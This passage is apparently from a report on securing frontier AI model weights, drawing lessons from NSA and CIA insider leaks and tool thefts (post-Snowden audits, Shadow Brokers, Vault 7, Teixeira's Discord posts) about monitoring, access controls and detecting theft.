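The auditors concluded that the NSA's actions "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats". They blamed the lack of a strategy, saying the agency had started acting before it worked out which risks mattered most or how it would know when a measure was complete. In some cases officials wrote the internal report on a measure after announcing that the measure was finished.

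The auditors had chosen these seven of the 40 measures for their risk, so the NSA may have done better on the other 33. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence counted four of the 40 as still unfinished in August 2016, but it presumably relied on the NSA's own records of what it had completed, which the auditors had just found unreliable.

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, replied that the agency had made extensive progress in a short time and considered it "a good news story". He wrote that its approach had been reactive because the danger was urgent. That defence is fair for 2013 but weaker for 2016. He accepted all the recommendations, but the auditors noted that his plans still did not extend automated monitoring to every privileged user.

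Smithberger also pointed to the government's policy shift from "need to know" towards "need to share", which had changed how the agencies' computer systems had to work. Sharing lets agencies combine what they know, but it also gives more people access to each secret. The government would be under the same pressure to share any frontier models it held, and the model-sharing exchanges in Trump's June memorandum are an example.

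### Audits since 2018

In July 2018 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2018), the agency's internal watchdog, released an unclassified version of its half-yearly report to Congress for the first time. As Ackerman (2018) reported in *NSA Watchdog*, the inspector general had found "many instances of non-compliance" with the rules for protecting networks and data. Security plans were inaccurate or incomplete, the NSA had not carried out its plans for two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, and staff were not scanning removable media for viruses. The previous October, a former employee had told the *Daily Beast* that most operators knew how to get anything they wanted off the classified networks, even without a USB drive. This claim comes from one anonymous person, but it is consistent with the inspector general's findings.

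A year later, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general had again criticized the security plans, the two-person controls and the handling of removable media, and ClearanceJobs found the same criticisms in the report for mid-2021. The wording barely changed, so the inspector general may have been carrying forward old recommendations that the NSA had not closed, without inspecting everything again. Even if so, eight years after Snowden's leaks the NSA had not properly put in place the two-person controls it had adopted because of him.

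A more recent audit is broader and harder to interpret. Between October 2024 and May 2025, an outside accounting firm tested the NSA's information security against the law that sets standards for federal agencies. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), the firm made 13 findings, which it traced to managers not consistently enforcing the agency's security policies, and concluded that the programme as a whole was not "effective". That rating requires at least four out of five on a maturity scale, so the NSA may have decent defences that it applies unevenly. The inspector general's public summary gives no separate conclusion about insider threats.

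### The NSA's account of its monitoring

The NSA described its security more favourably in a statement for FCW's *Watchdog*, a news report on the 2016 audit. It said that it ran one of the most complicated computer environments in the world, had built a "comprehensive and layered" set of defences, and was always looking for improvements.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article about protecting model weights, includes an account of the NSA's response from Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer in the years after the leak. She said the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a real threat, and it began to treat every individual as a security risk. Its insider threat programmes monitored everyone for unusual activity. Two authorised people had to approve high-risk tasks and decisions involving sensitive data, and independent auditors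 checked for rule violations.

Neuberger described the system as the NSA designed it, while the inspectors checked how much of it was in place, so both accounts can be true. As designed, her measures would have addressed much of what went wrong in Hawaii. Monitoring every kind of workstation would have closed the gap Snowden used. It would have helped less against the bulk downloads, which looked like his normal work. The second signature would have helped more with those, if the signer understood the transfer and felt free to refuse it.

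Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI lab does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group. That makes Neuberger's kind of monitoring more practical, because a security team can watch a few dozen people far more closely than several thousand. The group would have to include server administrators, who do the kind of job Snowden had, unless special hardware kept them from reaching the decrypted weights.

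## The Shadow Brokers' release of NSA hacking tools

On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account in the name of the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Snowden's documents had mostly described what the agency could do, but the Shadow Brokers had the working code, which anyone who obtained it could use to break into computers much as the NSA did.

The tools came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign computers and had once offered Snowden a job. The NSA later dropped the name but brought it back in July, according to *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026). Much of TAO's work was so sensitive that staff at first kept it only in safes. Eventually the weight of the safes threatened the building, so the NSA allowed locked filing cabinets instead. An NSA veteran recalled this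 in *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a November 2017 *New York Times* investigation.

Hacking tools resemble model weights more closely than personnel files or surveillance documents do, because whoever copies them gains an ability.

### The releases and the attacks that followed

The Shadow Brokers posted a free sample in August 2016 that included tools for breaking into network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The Intercept compared the sample with unpublished documents from Snowden and confirmed that the software was authentic, according to Common Dreams' *NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016).

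The group's asking price was improbably high. On 8 April 2017 it gave away what seemed to be the rest of its collection, apparently in protest at President Trump's missile strike on Syria. In *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper*, Clary (2017) thought the affair might be over. On 14 April the group published a large set of tools for attacking Windows. In *Hackers have just dumped a treasure trove of NSA data*, Farrell called this plausibly the most important release of NSA hacking tools so far.

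The Windows tools included EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system). The NSA had been using it for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). The Shadow Brokers also published scripts the NSA used to look for other countries' hackers. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (2018) says the scripts showed the agency was tracking at least 45 foreign operations in 2013.

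Within a month, other hackers were using EternalBlue. WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment in Bitcoin, started spreading on 12 May 2017. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* reported more than 300,000 infected computers. The US government believes North Korea was responsible.

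NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments formally blamed Russia the next February (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*).

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired*, in a passage quoted by Xanni (2018). Losses reported by individual victims give a lower but firmer total. FedEx alone put its loss at $300 million. In 2020, prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and cited nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. NotPetya would have done some damage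 even without the exploits stolen from the NSA, because it could also spread using passwords it collected from infected machines.

The NSA also lost the use of its tools. In November 2017 it was still replacing many of them and starting fewer new operations. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, said that every such leak means having to "start over".

### How the tools may have got out

The source of the tools is still publicly unknown. *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (Abdollah and Tucker, 2019) reported that, by July 2019, the US government had not said whether it suspected an insider, Russian intelligence or somebody else. The government has not publicly charged anyone or officially attributed the leak since.

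Investigators first focused on a possible mistake by an NSA operator. NSA hackers work through outside computers with no visible connection to the agency, often called staging servers, and store the tools they need there. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (September 2016) cited four people with direct knowledge of the FBI-led investigation. They said its main theory was that an employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them. They said the person had admitted the mistake soon afterwards. Investigators had not ruled out that the person exposed the tools on purpose, or that several people had made similar mistakes.

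Snowden had suggested much the same on Twitter a month earlier. In posts collected in Truthdig's *Edward Snowden Calls the Hack of NSA Hackers by 'Shadow Brokers'*, he wrote that TAO's hackers were told not to leave their tools on a server after an operation, but that "people get lazy". He added that rivals had broken into such servers before, but that this was the first time one had publicized it.

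Reuters published its story almost seven months before the Windows tools came out, so its sources were explaining only the first release. In May 2017, the security expert Bruce Schneier sorted the material into four sets in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* and concluded that they almost certainly came from more than one place at the NSA. He had no access to the classified evidence and called his reasoning speculation.

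| Material | Clues to where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Tools for attacking routers | Apparently copied from a staging server |
| Tools for attacking mail servers | Similar identifying information to the router tools |
| Tools for attacking Windows | None of that identifying information; possibly a year or so older |
| An analyst's working files on breaking into SWIFT, the banking network | Apparently copied from an internal NSA computer that was connected to the internet |

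The *New York Times* reported further evidence that an insider was involved. The Shadow Brokers had complete tool kits, which someone could have carried out of the building on a USB drive. They also had presentation slides and other files not used for hacking, which an operator would have had little reason to put on a staging server. In April 2017 the group revealed that Jake Williams, a security consultant, had been a TAO hacker, which he had never disclosed, and posted technical details of his operations. Williams thought the writer was either a well-placed insider or someone who had stolen a lot of operational data. Insiders do sell this kind of material, as an executive at a defence contractor later did with exploits.

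Schneier doubted that a whistleblower would have kept attack tools for three years and then released them without making a political point. He also doubted that a foreign government would publish material from its spy inside the NSA while the spy was still in danger. He guessed that if there was a spy, the NSA had caught the person before the first release.

A break-in at the NSA itself is also possible. The officials running the investigation discounted this in 2016, but some TAO hackers thought skilled attackers could have got through the agency's defences, because TAO had broken through those of other countries. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still did not know whether the cause was a hack, an insider's leak or both.

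An operator's carelessness best explains the loss of the router tools, since the operator reportedly admitted the mistake and the files appear to have come from a staging server. Because it does not explain the slides and banking files well, the Shadow Brokers' material probably came from at least two separate losses. The public evidence does not show whether an insider was behind either.

The search for an insider was hard partly because TAO had grown so quickly that hundreds of people could have been the leaker. The NSA gave employees polygraph tests and suspended some of them. Nevo calculates that if 300 people can each be trusted with 99.9% confidence, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of them leaks. An agency that gave 300 people the ability to copy a model's weights would face similar odds, and the same trouble finding the leaker afterwards.

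### Harold Martin and Nghia Pho

While investigators looked for the source, two men who had worked for TAO went to prison for taking secrets home. Their convictions were for wilful retention of national defence information, which means keeping secrets without permission, and not for giving secrets to anyone else.

Harold Martin was a contractor who had worked at several government agencies, most recently the NSA. He took classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016, when FBI agents searched his house in Maryland two weeks after the Shadow Brokers first appeared. They found 50 terabytes of information in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*.

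Investigators had good reasons to suspect Martin. His collection included much of what the Shadow Brokers had. Hours before their first post, a Twitter account that investigators believed was his had asked someone for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks". But the Shadow Brokers kept publishing while he was in custody, and officials said they did not believe he had deliberately supplied the tools. They looked into whether somebody had stolen the files from him but have never publicly linked him to the Shadow Brokers.

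Nghia Pho was an NSA employee who developed software for TAO. From 2010 to March 2015 he took home Top Secret material on paper and in digital form. He was sentenced in September 2018 to 66 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, he forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives.

The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that an unnamed TAO developer had taken hacking tools home and that Russian hackers had copied them from his computer. The description fits Pho, although the Justice Department's announcement does not mention hackers. Even if Pho was the developer, nobody has shown that the Shadow Brokers' files came from his computer.

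The files' dates are another reason to doubt that they came from either man's collection. None of the Shadow Brokers' files is from later than 2013, but Pho kept taking material until 2015 and Martin until 2016. A thief who copied either collection near the end would probably have had newer files too, but may have chosen not to release them.

Whoever supplied the Shadow Brokers, these two cases show that the NSA's first reforms after Snowden did little to stop people from taking files home. The Secure the Net campaign began in June 2013, but Pho kept taking files for another 21 months and Martin for more than three years. Politico reported, according to Abdollah and Tucker, that Kaspersky, a security company in Moscow, received the Twitter message and warned the US government about Martin. If so, the NSA relied on a Russian company to discover a contractor who had been stealing for almost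 two decades.

Martin's 50 terabytes would be several times the size of a frontier model's weights in 2024. He collected the data over many years, and some of it may not have been classified. Still, the amount he took did not expose him. Marlisa Smith, the NSA's director of security and counterintelligence, said in 2019 that the agency had since increased its monitoring of employees, but that the risk from insiders would never fall to zero.

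### Tools captured in use

Another group had versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. *Buckeye*, from the security company Symantec, traces attacks by a group of that name, which researchers link to China. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye used a variant of one of TAO's back doors against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. This was over four months before the Shadow Brokers announced their auction and a year before they published the back door.

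Buckeye's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers released and seemed to be newer. The group also never used TAO's program for managing its tools, so it had probably obtained only a few of them. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded network traffic, perhaps during an NSA attack, and built its own version from what it captured. Symantec found less support for the possibilities that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider, and wrote that how Buckeye got them "remains unknown".

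If Buckeye did capture the tools this way, the theft did not require a careless operator or a dishonest employee. A hacking tool has to reach the target's computer to work, and the target may be recording what arrives. So the NSA could lose a tool the first time someone used it, even if the agency stored its own copies securely.

The NSA had trouble finding out whether others had its tools. Reuters reported that after the NSA learned of the operator's mistake, it adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the exposed tools. The sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so the NSA did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers immediately. But Buckeye used NSA tools against a target in Belgium, an American ally. The sensors may not have been set to detect those particular tools, but the lack of detections was still weak evidence that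 nobody else had the NSA's tools. A lack of detections would be even weaker evidence that nobody had stolen model weights, because a thief can run them where the NSA can't see.

Model weights are much less exposed to capture by a target than hacking tools are. A model can run on a server far from the computer under attack, so someone who recorded an attack the model planned would get the attack code but not the weights.

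The careless operator's mistake is more relevant. If the armed forces wanted a model that worked when communications failed, they might install the weights at overseas bases or on ships. Staff at each site would then have to remember to delete old copies and guard the current one, as NSA operators had to clear their staging servers. Keeping the weights at one site and letting staff use the model over a network would avoid most of this risk, but the model would be unavailable whenever the connection failed. AI developers take a similar risk when they run a model in several data centres, though they don't need to put it in a war zone.

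### Patching as a remedy

The NSA could limit the damage by telling the software makers about the flaws so they could fix them, but it was slow to do so. It learned in about 2013 that its operator had exposed the tools for attacking network equipment, but it did not warn the manufacturers then, and they issued patches only after the Shadow Brokers' release. Some NSA staff had also wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, but the agency would then have lost one of its best sources of intelligence.

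The NSA eventually told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. By then the Shadow Brokers had advertised what they held. emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* calculated that the NSA had at least 96 days' notice of the Windows files before their release in April. Microsoft said that month that only reporters had contacted it about the Shadow Brokers' material. Both accounts could be true if the NSA reported the flaw without mentioning the theft.

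Microsoft released the patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. Both attacks still did enormous damage because many people had not installed the patch. CyberScoop reported that millions of systems were still unpatched after Microsoft issued further updates in May. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that customers had to keep their systems up to date. He also blamed governments for hoarding software flaws, citing the CIA's leaked hacking tools as another case, and compared the theft of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

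In 2017 the government revised its rules for deciding when to disclose a flaw, putting more emphasis on telling the software maker. The NSA later reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, according to Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw*. Disclosing flaws leaves fewer unrepaired ones for a thief to exploit, though it does not prevent theft.

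Stolen weights have no remedy like a patch, which permanently closes a flaw on every computer that installs it. A prompt warning would still help, because software makers could use the original model to find and repair flaws that the thief might find with the stolen copy. But they would have to repair each flaw separately while the thief kept looking for more. They also could not start until they knew about the theft, and an agency that wanted to watch what the thief did with the model might delay telling them, much as the NSA did.

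## Vault 7 and the theft of the CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's Windows tools, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the CIA. WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents that people send it, called the collection Vault 7. The files came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that breaks into foreign computers. Fortune (2024) reported that they revealed how the agency hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices.

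The public knows far more about this theft than about the Shadow Brokers'. A jury has convicted someone of it, and the CIA examined its own failings in its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), a blunt internal document, classified Top Secret and addressed to the agency's director. Prosecutors used a redacted excerpt as trial evidence in 2020. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, then obtained the excerpt from the Justice Department and released it, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

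By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools, mostly as user and training guides. It released only limited source code, so it gave other hackers less usable material than the Shadow Brokers had. Prosecutors nevertheless put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### An administrator with a grievance

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the center from 2012 to 2016 and for a time also helped administer a server the developers used. The theft followed an office feud, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after disputes with a fellow developer. In April, he used his administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The CIA noticed and warned him. The center's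 leaders also ordered that administrator rights be transferred immediately from the developers, including Schulte, to another division.

Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his rights, and the session stayed open afterwards. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the archives of the center's tools. He then put the network back as it had been and deleted hundreds of log files. At home he sent the files to WikiLeaks with software that hides a sender's identity, and on 5 May he wiped his computer's drives. He stayed at the CIA until November.

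The CIA had caught a privileged user breaking the rules and rightly decided to take his privileges away, but it carried out the decision badly. Revoking someone's rights has to end the sessions they already have open, just as a change of job should have ended Snowden's access to his old workstation. The deleted logs point to another weakness, since an administrator should not be able to erase the record of administrators' actions. Sending a copy of every log entry to a machine that a different team controls would largely solve this.

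Schulte's managers had more warning than Snowden's did. He had sought a restraining order against a colleague, and the CIA's security staff knew that his behaviour was getting worse. The task force found that the agency had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs. Its managers and its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not always share enough information to form a full picture of an employee.

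### Why the estimate runs from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes

The CIA task force estimated that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which it said was equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word. The upper estimate is about 190 times the lower.

The range is so wide because the CIA had not been monitoring the network that held the tools. This was DevLAN, the center's software development network, which was separate from the agency's main network. It lacked user activity monitoring (software that records what people do on a network and flags unusual behaviour) and a robust way to audit what happened on its servers. The investigators therefore had to estimate the loss from what WikiLeaks published and what a thief could have reached. The lower figure is presumably the smallest theft that would explain what WikiLeaks had,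 and the upper figure a theft of nearly everything within reach. The task force called its views on the size and timing of the loss "educated assumptions".

If investigators knew only that a thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, they would not know whether the theft included an AI model's weights. A frontier model of 2024 would be too large to fit in 180 gigabytes, but 34 terabytes could include several.

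### "We might still be unaware of the loss"

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement, 321 days after it happened. The task force wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same would be true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, which included DevLAN.

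That addition matters more than the remark about Vault 7, because it means that in 2017 the CIA could not have known whether another country had already stolen data from many of its systems. The agency learned about this theft because the thief gave the files to WikiLeaks, which published them. A foreign intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret, and it could then watch the CIA go on using tools that the service could now recognise.

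The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that files are safe if monitoring would miss most thefts, and almost no evidence if the network has no monitoring. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a foreign state has stolen from a particular system. If their monitoring would catch nine thefts in ten, detecting nothing should lower their estimate to about 2%. If it would catch only one in ten, detecting nothing should lower it only to about 18%. The 20% is invented, but the pattern holds for other starting points.

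Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and Schulte all wanted publicity, or dealt with people who did, so the famous leaks probably under-represent quiet thefts on behalf of governments. The same bias applies to AI companies, which would also miss quiet thefts if they did not monitor their own staff.

### Certified, accredited and insecure

DevLAN had passed the two security checks that government systems usually go through before use. Assessors test the system against a list of required safeguards (certification), and a senior official accepts any remaining risk (accreditation). The Center for Cyber Intelligence argued that the network had "complied with all Agency requirements" at the time of the breach, and the CIA task force agreed.

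Unlike OPM, which had been running 11 major systems without a valid authorisation, DevLAN had paperwork that an auditor would have found in order. The fault lay in the requirements for a network of this kind, which did not include activity monitoring or several other safeguards that the CIA's main network had. If an agency that held model weights said its computing site was accredited, it would be worth asking what the accreditation required and whether anyone had tested the site by trying to smuggle out a large file.

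The task force called the center's daily security practices "woefully lax". Users shared administrator-level passwords. According to an account of the trial evidence quoted in Schneier on Security's *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired*, the password for the machine that held the stolen tools was "123ABCdef", and the team had posted its passwords on its own intranet. Shared passwords are easy to steal, and they make a theft harder to trace, because a log can record which account copied a file but not which member of the team was using it.

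The network had no effective controls on removable media either. By then, three years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA was at least trying to limit who could use portable drives. The task force admitted that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies.

Most of the center's sensitive hacking tools were not in the compartments that RAND's SL5 calls for, so a developer could reach tools unrelated to their work. Because those compartments were missing, Vault 7 is better evidence about whether an agency will use them on software still in development than about how well they work. Compartments make it harder for developers to borrow each other's code, and engineers adapting a frontier model for an agency would have the same reason to object to them.

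Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The tools WikiLeaks exposed dated from 2013 to 2016, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says*. One evening's access therefore gave Schulte several years of work, which he took from backups. An agency that protected the running copy of a model but neglected its backups would be open to the same kind of theft.

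The center also had no plan to limit the damage if its tools got out. Its staff's job was breaking into other people's networks, so they must have known the risks. The task force's explanation was that the center was hurrying to meet growing demand for hacking tools and, over several years, had come to put "creativity and collaboration" ahead of security.

### Enterprise systems and mission systems

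The CIA task force distinguished between the agency's enterprise system and its mission systems. The enterprise system was the main network, which had activity monitoring and was run by central IT staff. A mission system was any system for collecting, storing, processing or communicating information that was managed by a mission component, one of the units that do the agency's intelligence work.

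The CIA had been an early leader in securing its enterprise system. But for years its mission units had built and run their own systems outside the control of central IT, because they wanted particular functions quickly. The task force accepted that these needs were often genuine, but it called the result "shadow IT" and complained that the owners of mission systems could decide "how or if they will police themselves". No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one was not.

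The CIA gave extra security reviews and training to privileged users on the enterprise system, but not to those on mission systems, who included the developers of its hacking tools. It had been slow to extend monitoring to systems off the main network, partly because it spent the money elsewhere and partly because staff resisted.

The CIA guarded its general office network better than its hacking tools, so the tools might have been safer on that network. Intelligence secrets at OPM, by contrast, had poor protection because they were on an ordinary civilian network.

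A frontier model could easily end up on what the task force defined as a mission system, since the computers running it would count as one if a unit of analysts or hackers managed them. The unit would want the model working soon and available to many of its people, and it could plausibly argue for skipping any safeguard that got in the way. The high-security computing sites in Trump's June memorandum might avoid this problem if one official were responsible for each site's security and could refuse to let it open. AI developers probably have a similar split between the office systems their IT departments run and the research clusters where engineers work with the weights.

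### The Gold folder

The theft seems to have missed the most valuable files on DevLAN. A folder called Gold held the final versions of all the developed tools, with their source code. The CIA task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything from two other parts of the network, Stash (where developers kept source code) and Confluence (where they shared documents), but judged "with moderate confidence" that it did not have Gold. American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and rests on credible information, but lacks the evidence for a firmer one.

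The CIA had protected Gold better than the files around it. The folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to export. And WikiLeaks had been publishing material from Stash, although Gold contained newer, easier-to-use versions of the tools.

None of this is conclusive. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive, and it published little of the source code that the task force thought it had, so it might have held Gold back too. The task force's own upper estimate of 34 terabytes weakens the argument from size, because it would leave plenty of room for Gold. The judgement also covers only what WikiLeaks had, and Schulte may have copied more. Prosecutors later said that he stole the "entire" archives of the center's tool development, though they may have meant only the backups of Stash and Confluence.

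If the judgement is right, the Gold folder is the best evidence in these cases that a government agency can keep a large and valuable file safe. The folder was on a badly run network, within reach of an administrator who was willing to steal, on an evening when nobody was watching. It had stronger protection than the files he took, and it probably never left the building.

Gold also resembles a model's weights in being a finished product of several terabytes. It was both better protected and larger than the rest, so we can't tell which saved it. If it was the protection, an agency could protect weights the same way, even on a poorly secured network. If it was the size, weights would benefit with no extra effort, but only against a thief in a hurry. Schulte had one evening, and several terabytes can take hours to copy, whereas Harold Martin took home far more than that over almost two decades.

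### Schulte's defence

Schulte denied the theft, and his defence relied on failings that the CIA had found in itself. At his first trial, in 2020, the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the theft charges. He represented himself at the retrial in 2022. In his closing argument, he said that "hundreds of people" could have stolen the files and that he had no motive, according to the Associated Press' *Acting as own lawyer, accused CIA coder argues for acquittal*. Courthouse News reported that he also argued the system was so insecure and poorly monitored that the government "cannot know" who had committed the crime, when or how. It also reported his complaint that prosecutors had never said what device he had supposedly copied the backups onto.

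"Hundreds" may not have been much of an exaggeration. In jail, Schulte wrote a description of some 200 people who might have had access to DevLAN's backups and sent it to a *Washington Post* reporter. Emptywheel's *The Discovery Refrigerator* reports that the jury found the description to be national defence information, which suggests that Schulte did not simply invent it.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who advised the defence, argued in 2020 that one of Schulte's colleagues could have reached the backups with just a common password. The government had said that the colleague lacked the administrator privileges needed to reach them. The blog emptywheel (2020) dismissed Bellovin's point about the colleague as frivolous, but his description of the network's security agrees with what the task force had written.

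The second jury convicted Schulte on nine counts. The judge, Jesse Furman, threw out an obstruction count the following year but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury convicted him over images of child sexual abuse that FBI agents had found on his computer. In February 2024 Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, including 33 years and four months for the crimes connected with the leak. It was the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*. Furman said that the full damage would probably never be known.

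The government identified a culprit despite the deleted logs and shared passwords, but proving the theft took more than six years and two juries. The long prison sentence might deter another employee with a grudge, but it would do less to deter someone who expected to leave no trace or who planned to be in another country by the time anyone investigated.

### Evidence of reform

The CIA task force recommended stricter rules for hacking tools and for exploits of flaws unknown to the software's maker. It wanted the agency to separate the tools, the knowledge about them and the people who worked on them, and to strictly enforce need to know. There is little public evidence of how far the CIA has done this. The NSA's inspector general, by contrast, publishes summaries that let outsiders follow the NSA's slow progress since Snowden.

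In a June 2020 letter, Wyden asked John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence and later the CIA's director, whether the intelligence agencies' shared Top Secret network had multi-factor authentication yet. He also asked whether Ratcliffe would adopt 22 security recommendations from the intelligence agencies' inspector general. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks*, a 2014 law had exempted the intelligence agencies from Homeland Security's cybersecurity requirements. Congress had expected the agencies to exceed those requirements, and Wyden now called the exemption a mistake.

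Ending the exemption would probably have done little to stop Schulte. The requirements Wyden listed as unmet concerned fake emails and attacks on website addresses, whereas Schulte was a dishonest administrator on DevLAN, an isolated network. Civilian agencies, which have no exemption, often fail to comply with their requirements, and most failed to comply with CISA's order on cloud settings. Multi-factor authentication on classified networks is a better idea, because it ties each login to a person even when a team shares a password.

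A recent criminal case suggests that the CIA now keeps better records, at least on some systems. On 23 October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor, and charged him with passing secrets to a journalist. He has not been convicted, and the details come from an FBI affidavit that Gosztola (2026) describes in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*. The FBI alleges that Brinksman read reports in a classified CIA database, then called the journalist with his notes from his car, where he had left his phone. Investigators checked who had opened the reports and who had visited the journalist's website. Six people had visited the site, but only Brinksman had viewed all five reports and the five articles based on them.

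Nobody could have done this on DevLAN in 2016. But the investigators were using the records to explain a leak that was already public. The first article appeared on 11 March, more than seven months before the arrest. The government also alleges that Brinksman repeatedly opened reports outside his work duties, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). If so, the database recorded a breach of need to know without preventing it. A model's weights are far too large to dictate over the phone, so nobody could steal them by the route he allegedly used. The delay is more worrying, because records consulted only after a leak becomes public are of little use against a thief who never publishes.

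In November hackers got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse publicly available information. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the breach had not affected any classified information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites another who said no other systems were at risk at the time. If both sources are right, the separation between the agencies' unclassified and classified networks held.

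## The 2023 leak of classified documents on Discord

In April 2023, nearly ten years after the Snowden leaks, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had spent more than a year posting American intelligence on Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games. Some of his posts described troop movements in Ukraine and the schedule for Western weapons deliveries. He also admitted posting about an adversary's plans to harm American forces overseas, as Michael Casey reported for the Associated Press.

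Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, said in the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* that Teixeira was trying "to impress anonymous friends on the internet". Teixeira seems to have had neither Snowden's political purpose nor Schulte's grudge. Security officers who look for spies watch for foreign contacts and unexplained money, and someone showing off to friends may have neither.

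### Typed notes, then photographed printouts

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence in 2021. He maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other members of the 102nd Intelligence Wing used at Otis Air National Guard Base. According to C4ISRNET, his job did not involve handling intelligence, but he could reach it because he looked after the computers that stored and transmitted it.

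Teixeira used a secure workstation to run hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his duties, and he read and printed documents he found. Prosecutors described nothing as technical as Snowden's use of an administrator's rights to search other people's drives.

At first Teixeira typed out what he had read and posted it as text. Prosecutors date the first posts to around January 2022, while the Air Force's inspector general dates them to February. Later he printed whole pages, took them out of the secure building and posted photographs of them. Nearly all the photographed documents carried classification markings. *The Washington Post* obtained more than 300 images, according to The Day's *Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to leaking intelligence documents on Discord*.

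He posted in three Discord servers, which are chat groups that people join by invitation or link. They had more than 150 members in total, and the FBI said that foreign nationals had received some of the material (Perez, 2023, *Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says*). He meant the material for friends, but it had reached other countries before the government knew about the leak.

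The material started appearing on other Discord servers in late February 2023. One user posted ten of the photographs on a server for Minecraft players. They reached Twitter in March. The Pentagon acknowledged a serious leak in early April, and the FBI arrested Teixeira on 13 April, about 14 months after the date the inspector general gives for his first posts.

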